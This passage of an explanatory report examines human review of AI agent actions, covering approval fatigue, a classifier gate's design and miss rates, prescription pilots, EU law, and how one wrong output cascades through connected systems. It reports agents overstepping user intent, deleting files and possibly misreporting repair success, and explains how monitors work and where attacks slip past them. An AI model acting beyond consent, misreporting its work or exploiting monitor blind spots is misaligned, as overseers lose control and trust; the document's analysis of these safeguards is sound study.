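This may well understate how carefully people protect their own work, because the testers were in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) supports this reading. It covers studies of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Nine found the bias and four did not. All four had experts doing tasks that matched their jobs, while five of the nine used online crowd workers, who are paid to finish quickly.

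The effort needed to correct an AI's output also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels and corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra work. A screen that offers one-click approval but requires a long form for refusal therefore makes mistaken approvals more likely.

Many users avoid the prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 cases the user had allowed actions to run without a prompt. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off.

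Letting people write standing rules doesn't solve the problem either. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action individually. For the second group, a model allowed some actions and sent the rest, including all seven excessive ones, to the person for approval. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

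| Who decided | Excessive actions blocked |
|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 59.6% |
| A model first, then the user | 53.9% |
| The user's own rules, then the user | 39.6% |

People chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, which mostly postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Some of these approvals were sensible, since the most popular excessive action was a call to the airport to confirm a flight. But about a third of those who approved every action individually also let the agent read private messages, permanently delete an old timesheet or look at recent bank transactions.

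### Replacing routine approvals with a classifier

In August 2026, Anthropic made *auto mode* the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its non-enterprise plans. It replaces most permission prompts with a model-based gate of the kind discussed earlier. An action passes through up to three checks:

1. Actions that only read, such as searching files, go ahead, as do those that a sufficiently narrow user rule allows.
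2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because version control can undo them.
3. A classifier, which is a second model, judges everything else. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking. If it blocks the action, it examines the case again with written reasoning.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. A hijacked agent therefore can't justify its actions to the classifier, and the classifier doesn't read the hostile text that hijacked the agent. After a refusal, Claude can try another approach. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to approve actions again.

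When Anthropic gave the classifier the same dangerous commands as the 1,053 testers, it blocked 937 of them (89.0%). The testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. Adding a tired human to the classifier would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%, but would have required a prompt for every action.

The classifier did worse on real mistakes, missing 17% of the 52 cases Anthropic collected in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In the cases it missed, it had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, "clean up the PR" (a pull request) does not give permission to overwrite the project's history. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff.

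These rates show why screening can pay when full review does not. Suppose one action in 1,000 is wrong, and keep the $4 review, the 80% catch rate and the $1,000 loss:

| For every 1,000 actions | Requests to a person | Cost of review | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews everything | 1,000 | $4,000 | $800 |
| A person reviews what the classifier flags | About 5 | $19 | $664 |
| The system blocks what the classifier flags | 0 | $0 | $830 |

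Asking a person to review flagged actions prevents less loss than blocking them all, because the reviewer approves some of the real errors. But the reviewer can also release the legitimate actions that the classifier flagged, of which there are about four. On these figures, review is worthwhile only if blocking a legitimate action costs more than about $46. Blocking will often cost less than that for a coding agent that can usually find another way to do its task.

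The best argument for auto mode is that, in practice, people mostly click "approve" or switch the prompts off. Auto mode also isn't subject to fatigue, and its block rate stayed flat however long the session lasted. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

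All these figures come from the company that sells the product, although outside firms ran some of the tests. In one, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. That result is mostly due to the models rather than the classifier, since only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models even with no permission checks. Another firm, Apollo Research, attacked the classifier more directly. The classifier missed 12% of Apollo's attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

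A classifier also has blind spots that all its users share, so an attacker who finds one can use it against all of them. It lacks information that nobody has typed, such as the fact that a customer's presentation depends on a particular server this afternoon. And as people stop seeing routine requests, they may become worse at judging the rare ones that reach them.

Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and concedes that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who really does read each request. The case for replacing routine approvals is strong when actions are frequent and reversible, but weak for a payment to a new recipient or the deletion of a database. A few careful reviews of such actions a day take little time, and the harm from a single missed mistake could outweigh the time saved by skipping them all.

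### Loosening review by stages

An operator who wants to reduce human review has to decide how much evidence to require first. Utah's pilot with the company Nolla Health, which began in October 2026, sets conditions for reducing review. Adults with mild or moderate acne answer questions and scan their faces with a phone, and an AI system can then prescribe a treatment from a short list of creams and gels. Fixed rules exclude some patients, including those who are pregnant or have severe acne.

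ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages of review and gives the number of patients in each. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the same three levels of review. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, with up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician checks a 10% sample each month, plus every case involving a side effect or an escalation to a human. By contrast, ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) mentions only one physician in the first stage and a weekly sample in the third.

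If a share *e* of prescriptions is wrong and physicians recognise every error, the chance that they find at least one in a stage of *n* prescriptions is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*. This chance is 95% when *e* ≈ 3/*n*, so a stage in which they find no errors is good evidence only that the error rate is below about 3/*n*.

| Stage | Prescriptions checked | Error rate it would probably detect |
|---|---|---|
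| Approval in advance | 100 | 3% |
| Review afterwards | 500 | 0.6% |
| Monthly sample, if the system issues 1,000 a month | 100 a month | 3% in one month, 1% in three months |

This assumes one prescription per patient. If the physicians recognise only 80% of errors, the first two figures rise to 3.7% and 0.75%. In the earlier example, review was no longer worthwhile when the error rate was below 0.5%. A hundred correct prescriptions aren't enough to show that a system's error rate is that low, and even 500 are slightly too few.

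The sample is least effective at catching a sudden change. If a software update made 1% of prescriptions wrong, the system would issue about 30 wrong ones before the sample had a 95% chance of including one. The evidence from the first two stages applies only to the version of the system that treated those patients, so the pilot should return to an earlier stage after a major update.

To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. A system whose true agreement rate was 93% could still meet the agreement target by luck, with a 29% chance of at least 95 agreements in 100 cases. The AI's suggestion can also inflate agreement by anchoring physicians' judgment. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on pathologists' use of AI, describes measuring this effect by recording a person's judgment first, then counting how often a wrong suggestion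 overturns a correct judgment. Utah could do the same by having physicians choose a treatment before they see the system's choice.

Like any staged rollout, the pilot will probably miss very rare errors, so it relies on limiting the harm they can do. A wrong acne cream, for example, rarely does lasting harm. Other automated actions can be limited in the same way. A company could let an agent issue refunds of up to $50 after a few hundred correct ones, but that record would be little evidence that the agent can safely approve a $100,000 payment.

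Utah had already learned that a system can reach a required total with few or no prescriptions for some drugs. Its earlier pilot with the company Doctronic covers refills of 192 drugs, according to Stanford University's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Originally, the system could advance after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of little more than one per drug. The state now requires 250 within each group of medications before that group advances.

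Under the pilot, Nolla must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the system then returns to full human review. Many companies that loosen approval for their agents have no such rule, so review increases only if someone notices a problem and argues for more.

Every prescription goes out under a physician's name and licence, which gives the patient someone to hold responsible, but in the last stage most prescriptions will have had no individual review. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also forbids Nolla from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's output. This matters for the review formula because a company that pays for reviews but not for errors will buy too few reviews.

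### European law on decisions without a person

Two European laws rely on human review, and a person who approves everything doesn't satisfy either of them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan is a standard example. A decision about a $20 refund probably isn't significant enough, and an agent's order to buy shares for its own user isn't the kind of decision the article covers.

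Article 22 allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when a law authorises them, or when the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, token human involvement doesn't exempt a decision from the article, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The article would therefore still apply to a bank whose employee approved every refusal without reading it.

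The EU's Court of Justice extended this reasoning to decisions split between companies in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, neither company might have to explain the outcome, because the bank hadn't calculated the score.

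The ruling matters when one firm's model feeds another firm's system, because the first firm can't assume that its model only advises just because the other firm's system acts. If a supplier's model rates loan applicants and a lender's software nearly always follows the rating, the rating may count as the decision. If the lender's reviewers approved 97% of the model's ratings, that wouldn't prove on its own whether the model was making the decisions, but the lender would want to be able to show that its reviewers sometimes reach a different conclusion, and why.

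In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The proposal is separate from the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, so companies should check which wording of Article 22 is in force before relying on the exception.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used to assess creditworthiness or select job applicants, to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on that output), override the system and stop it. The article doesn't generally require someone to approve each action, so monitoring with a working stop control may be enough for some systems. For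 certain remote biometric identification systems, however, it requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties were originally set to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The postponement doesn't affect the GDPR, so a bank that lets an agent refuse loans under the contract exception must already give applicants access to a person who can change the outcome.

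## How one wrong output spreads through connected systems

A credit score like SCHUFA's can go to many lenders, so one wrong score can lead to several refusals. If a reviewer corrects one bank's decision, the other banks' refusals remain. A wrong model output can spread in the same way when several downstream systems receive it. The total harm then depends on how many further actions each wrong action causes.

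### Four ways a cascade grows

Suppose a supplier emails an online shop about one faulty batch of kettles. A model misreads the email and records that the supplier has recalled every kettle of that type. Five programs receive the record. They remove the kettle from the website, refund recent buyers, email those buyers a warning, cancel the shop's orders and stop its adverts. All five programs are working correctly, but they are acting on the same error.

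The systems also pass the record along without its source. The recall field in the product database accepts only "yes" or "no", so it can't show that a model inferred the answer from an email nobody had read. The refund program therefore handles the entry just as it would a notice from a safety regulator.

Systems can also make the same mistake because they share a model or a source. The shop may have told its purchasing agent to confirm a recall before cancelling orders. If that agent runs on the same model as the first system and reads the same email, it will probably misread it too. The shop's staff then find two records that agree, although both come from one misread email.

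Finally, the results of a wrong output can become new input. Worried customers respond to the warning by sending more complaints about the kettle. Another model, which monitors complaints for signs of dangerous products, then issues a stronger warning, which leads to more complaints. Real data now seems to support the false claim, and someone who looks only at the complaints would probably believe it.

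### The arithmetic of growth

Let *k* be the number of systems that receive the result of a wrong action, *a* the chance that each one acts on it, and *g* the share of those actions that gates stop. On average, each wrong action causes *R* more:

*R* = *k* × *a* × (1 − *g*)

Epidemiologists calculate the spread of an infection in much the same way. Counting the first wrong action, the expected total is

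1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *R*), if *R* < 1

If *R* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. For the kettle, *k* is 5, and suppose that *a* is 0.6.

| Share stopped | Growth *R* | Expected total after five rounds | Expected total in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 364 | No limit |
| 50% | 1.5 | 21 | No limit |
| 80% | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

In this example, a gate that stops half of all wrong actions slows the cascade but doesn't end it. To end it, the gate has to stop more than 1 − 1/(*k* × *a*) of them, which is two thirds here. Disconnecting three of the five receiving systems works just as well. The gate that stops half then gives a growth factor of 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6, the same as the better gate gives with all five.

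In practice, "no limit" means the cascade continues until it runs out of connected systems or something stops it. The cap on the number of actions described earlier limits the total whatever the value of *R*.

These are averages, and single cascades vary a lot. If the systems act independently, about 32% of cascades with a growth of 1.5 still die out by chance. An operator who has seen one wrong output die out therefore has little evidence that the next one will.

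The programs can also share a weakness that the averages don't show. Suppose all five use the same model, which always accepts the same 60% of errors and always rejects the rest. The average chance of acting is still 0.6, but for an error the model accepts, *a* is 1. Even with the gate that stops 80%, growth is then 5 × 1 × 0.2 = 1. The cascade no longer reliably dies out after a few actions, and connecting a sixth program would make it grow.

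### Gates with the same blind spot

Adding a second gate helps less if it misses the same errors as the first. The share that both miss is

*P*(both miss) = *P*(first misses) × *P*(second misses, given that the first missed)

If each of two gates misses 20% of wrong actions and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. But a wrong action that gets past one gate is often hard to detect, so it is more likely to get past the other.

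| Each gate misses | Of the first gate's misses, the second also misses | Both miss | Growth *R* for the kettle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% (independent) | 4% | 0.12 |
| 20% | 60% | 12% | 0.36 |
| 20% | 100% (identical gates) | 20% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 50% (independent) | 25% | 0.75 |
| 50% | 80% | 40% | 1.20 |

With the weaker pair of gates, the overlap decides whether the cascade dies out or grows.

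Anthropic's permission test, described earlier, shows this overlap. The human testers refused six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. If their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16, based on their overall refusal rate of 13.6%.

Two different models may miss fewer of the same errors than two copies of one model, but Ray's limit on judges with the same information still applies. For the kettle, a better second gate would look the product up in the regulator's public list of recalls, because a misread email has no effect on that list. An operator can measure the overlap between two gates by giving both the same 200 known errors and counting how many get past both. Testing each gate separately doesn't show this overlap.

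### Experiments on groups of agents

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared adding a factual error to one agent's input with adding the same error to the input that all the agents shared. The agents worked in groups to answer questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The groups ran on three of Alibaba's Qwen models and worked in six arrangements, including a chain, a vote and a debate.

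An error in one agent's input lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, depending on the model. The same error in the shared input lowered it by 16 to 27 points. Groups of agents can evidently compensate for one misinformed member, but voting helps little when all the agents have read the same false statement.

The largest of the three models had the highest accuracy in every arrangement before the errors were introduced, but it still lost 21 to 33 points when the error was in the shared input. The loss also depended on how the agents were connected. With the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a mesh of interconnected agents but only from 34% to 28% in an arrangement with a feedback round. Feedback can therefore correct errors as well as reinforce them, depending on what the agents receive. The figures measure wrong answers rather than wrong actions,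 such as payments or deletions, because these agents only answered questions.

Errors can also shrink as they pass along a chain of agents. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote a new answer. The researchers split the answers into single claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning weaker support from the evidence. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last.

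When false claims passed from one agent to the next, the receiving agent corrected 35.2% of them, weakened 19.4%, left 21.3% as false as before, and made 7.3% worse. This contradicts the usual assumption, found in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), that an agent will typically accept a flawed input uncritically and that the error will grow at each step.

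Some of the fall in scores, however, may come from switching models. Each model's average score matches the score for one position in the chain, so in the main runs GPT-5.3 evidently always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 third. In a separate test of different orders, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 had final scores of 0.326 and 0.338, compared with about 0.417 when that model answered alone. Passing the answer along does seem to help, but by less than the main runs suggest. Factual accuracy slipped from 0.789 to 0.769, partly because later agents deleted correct details along with false ones.

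Jamshidi and colleagues describe the chain with an equation much like the one for *R*. If *h*ᵢ is the error score of the *i*th answer, *α* the share of the previous score that carries over, and *δ* the error that each step adds because the question is unclear, then

*h*ᵢ = *α* × *h*ᵢ₋₁ + *δ*

When *α* is between 0 and 1, the score settles at *δ* / (1 − *α*). Extra agents can remove an inherited error, but not one that the question causes again at each agent. In the kettle example, the supplier's badly worded email would cause the error again in every agent that reads it.

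The two experiments are consistent once we account for the number of receivers. In the chains, each answer went to just one agent, and roughly 29% of claims stayed as false as before or got worse. If each answer went to four agents instead, and each agent passed on errors at the same rate, the number of errors would grow by a factor of about 4 × 0.29 = 1.16 at each step. This is a rough estimate, because the percentages include some claims that were true at the start, but it shows how a system can correct most errors at each step and still spread them.

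Neither experiment tested injected instructions, and Jamshidi and colleagues list prompt injection among the limitations of their study. An attacker would write the text so that later agents repeat it, as happened when Grok's reply named Bankrbot. The figure would therefore probably be higher than 29% in an attack.

### The false White House report of 2013

Connected systems could spread a false claim quickly even before large language models existed. On 23 April 2013, hackers used the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, to report falsely that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013) gives the time as 1:07 p.m. in Washington. The Dow Jones index of American share prices then fell from 14,697 to 14,554, or about 1%, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise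 AP Twitter account* (2013). The Trade, a magazine for professional traders, reports that four minutes later the index was back where it had started. International Business Times, citing Reuters, reports that the S&P 500, a broader index, briefly lost $136.5 billion in value.

The fall is well documented, but the role of automated trading is an inference. Joe Saluzzi, a trader, told NPR's Jim Zarroli that the speed was almost certainly due to high-speed trading programs, some of which use paid, machine-readable news feeds. A security consultant quoted in CRN's *AP Twitter Account Takeover, Rogue Tweet Leads To Market Hit* said only that the post could have triggered systems that monitor news feeds. Neither identified a program that sold because of the post. Human traders may also have sold after reading it, and some programs may have reacted only to the falling prices, in which case a gate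 on incoming news would not have stopped them.

Two simple checks would have raised doubts about the tweet. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* points out that the claim never appeared on AP's news wire, which supplies other media. AP also reportedly published its tweets through a tool called SocialFlow, while the attacker seems to have posted directly from the web, according to CRN. A trading program that waited for the claim to appear on the wire would not have sold because of the tweet.

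Such a program would also be slower when the news was true. Firms pay for machine-readable news because they want to trade first, so each has a reason to skip the check, even though all would be better off if everyone made it.

Twitter suspended the account after about 15 minutes and 4,000 retweets. Prices had probably recovered by then, so the suspension made little difference to the market. The recovery did not help investors who had sold near the bottom.

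### The intelligence report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the American military nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report. The account comes from CNN, where Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, broke the story in September. The claim passed through these steps:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot.
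2. The chatbot combined it with public sources and classified signals intelligence, and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated within the military.
4. Forces prepared to intercept the ship.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the boarding.

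All of this rests on anonymous sources. Four people described the plan to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air, according to the passages of CNN's story reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). One source called the report "entirely false" and said it almost started a war. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that Central Command, which oversees American forces in the region, did not immediately respond either.

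The third step matters most because it made a chatbot's answer look like any other intelligence report. ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) describes the format as one that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. Anyone who saw the claim in the chat window would have known it came from a chatbot. The new format removed this sign that the claim needed checking and added no evidence for it.

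People took part at every stage, but a commander who receives only the finished report is in the same position as the reviewers described earlier who saw a short description of an action. Having another person approve the report would probably have helped little unless that person could also examine the manifest and the chat.

The officials who stopped the operation went back to the underlying intelligence. They had time to do so because ships and aircraft take a while to get into position, though this delay was not intended as a safeguard. An automated system that acts on a report within a second leaves no time for anyone to check it.

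Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the American military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying information generated by AI. Units use different systems and safety procedures, so a unit that receives a report cannot assume that the sender checked it. A required field in the report could help by showing whether a person or a model made each central claim and which documents support it.

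### Which cascades have happened

In December 2025, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announced a list of risks for agents, separate from the list for language-model applications discussed earlier. Its eighth entry is *cascading failures*, which the security company Tenable (2025) summarises as a single error or false signal in one agent that spreads through linked agents and does more damage as it goes. An early draft by Henderson and Nagpal, *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI*, lists a hallucination, a malicious input, a corrupted tool and a compromised memory as possible starting points.

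According to the announcement, none of the ten risks is theoretical. It names an example incident for six of them, but not for cascading failures. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08*, a security vendor's summary of the entry, lists scenarios such as a trading cascade and a tainted software release that reaches every connected agent. These scenarios are reasonable to plan for, but they are not reports of actual events.

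The documented cases involve shorter chains. The transfer from Grok's wallet ended with one payment, and nobody has proved the whole chain behind the Cline release. The 2013 fall in share prices spread widely but involved no language models. In the ship case, people made the decisions and stopped in time.

Cascades that grow as they spread from agent to agent through a large network have been predicted, but the public record shows no case of one. That record is incomplete, because companies have little reason to announce such incidents. A company whose agents create false tickets for one another may also not recognise the tickets as one incident if its logs don't connect them.

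### Agents that repair running systems

One of the most detailed predictions concerns agents that fix software while customers are using it. Companies usually keep an engineer on call to respond when a service fails. Boris Tane argues that agents should respond first and call a person only when they can't solve the problem, and he has founded a company based on this idea. Hochstein, who writes about software failures, disagrees in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026).

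Hochstein accepts that agents will fix many faults, but he worries about the ones they try to fix and can't. An agent changes the system and makes things worse, then responds to the new symptoms with another change. When people finally step in, they have to understand the original fault and everything the agent has done since. He imagines them having to fight agents that are still making changes.

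This is the fourth kind of growth from the kettle example, because each repair produces the data that prompts the next one. It could plausibly happen even if the agent did nothing unusual, since Knight Capital's staff made their failure worse by trying to repair it.

Knight also weakens the comparison with human engineers, since it shows that they make bad repairs too. An agent can make bad repairs faster, but it can also record every change exactly, which a tired engineer may not do. Hochstein's other evidence is a talk about security incidents at OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which agents pursued their goals in unexpected ways. The talk supports his view that agents are hard to predict, but it is weaker evidence of how often their repairs fail, and he gives no example of the incident he expects.

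His argument is strongest on when people get involved. Tane's design relies on the agent to recognise that a problem is beyond it, and an agent that has misunderstood a fault may not recognise this. A fixed rule outside the agent would avoid relying on its judgement:

allow repair ⇔ *the operator can undo it* ∧ *no earlier repair in this incident has failed* ∧ *no person has taken over*

After one failed repair, the gate would block further changes and call an engineer, who would have a list of everything the agent had changed. If agents fixed nine in ten faults on the first attempt, engineers would still avoid most of the calls Tane wants to spare them. The rule has to measure failure independently, for example by whether customers can place orders again, because an agent could wrongly report success. Letting agents respond first to common faults seems reasonable under such a rule, but any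 company that lacks one and has enough faults will probably have an incident like Hochstein's eventually.

### Where a gate cuts a cascade

The best place for a gate depends on whether the receiving systems pass the error on. In the kettle example, growth is 3 without gates. The shop could put one gate before the recall enters the product database, or a gate at each later handoff. In the table, the false record counts as the first wrong action, and each gate is assumed to stop 80% of errors.

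| Gates | Expected wrong actions if the error spreads for one round | For five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 364 |
| One, before the record | 0.8 | 73 |
| One at each later handoff | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Both, with independent errors | 0.3 | 0.5 |

If the five programs act once and nothing follows, a single gate before the record is better than five gates and takes less work. It is also the last point where one decision can stop the error. But if the results feed other systems, any error that gets past that gate spreads freely, so the shop needs a gate that the error has to pass in every round. In a loop, one gate can do this. For the complaints about the kettle, the natural place is just before the monitoring model issues a new warning.

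Finding where an error started is hard because the system with the most visible errors may only have inherited them. Yu, Lu and colleagues disabled one agent in a group and tried to identify it. Choosing the agent whose output had changed most succeeded 43% of the time, while a method that subtracted the effects of earlier agents succeeded 77% of the time. In a separate test, they disabled agents' functions and then restored the instructions of one agent, chosen by the second method. This raised accuracy from 17% to 31%, nearly the 32% of an undamaged group. Someone investigating a wave of wrong refunds should therefore check what the refund program received before changing the program itself.

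That investigation is possible only if the output's provenance was passed along with it. The recall record needs an identifier for the original claim and must state the claim's source, whether a model or a person made it, and whether anyone has confirmed it. Every program that derives something from the record must copy this information. If the refund program drops it, later programs can't recover it by analysing the text, however good their gates are.

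With identifiers, a gate can count sources instead of messages:

act ⇔ *a trusted record confirms the claim* ∨ *at least two independent sources support it*

Under this rule, the 4,000 retweets of AP's false post would count as one source, as would the two agents that misread the supplier's email. Deciding which sources are independent still takes judgement, since two newspapers may both have copied a third.

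The same identifiers can break a loop, because a gate can refuse any evidence that the claim itself produced:

reject evidence *e* for claim *c* ⇔ *c* is among the origins of *e*

A reply to the shop's warning email would carry the warning's identifier, so it could not count as evidence for a stronger warning. If a customer reads the email and phones the shop about the kettle instead, the call has no identifier, and the shop would have to compare dates or ask why she is calling. Excluding replies would also discard some real complaints, because a customer whose kettle had caught fire might report it by replying to the email. Those replies should go to a person.

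Identifiers also help after the damage has begun. When the supplier explains that only one batch is faulty, the shop can use them to list every refund, email and cancelled order that came from the false record and correct each one. The correction has to reach every system that received the error, including those at other companies. Many of those systems will have stored the recall as a plain "yes" with no origin, so a company that receives such a claim should treat it as unconfirmed, even if the format is familiar.
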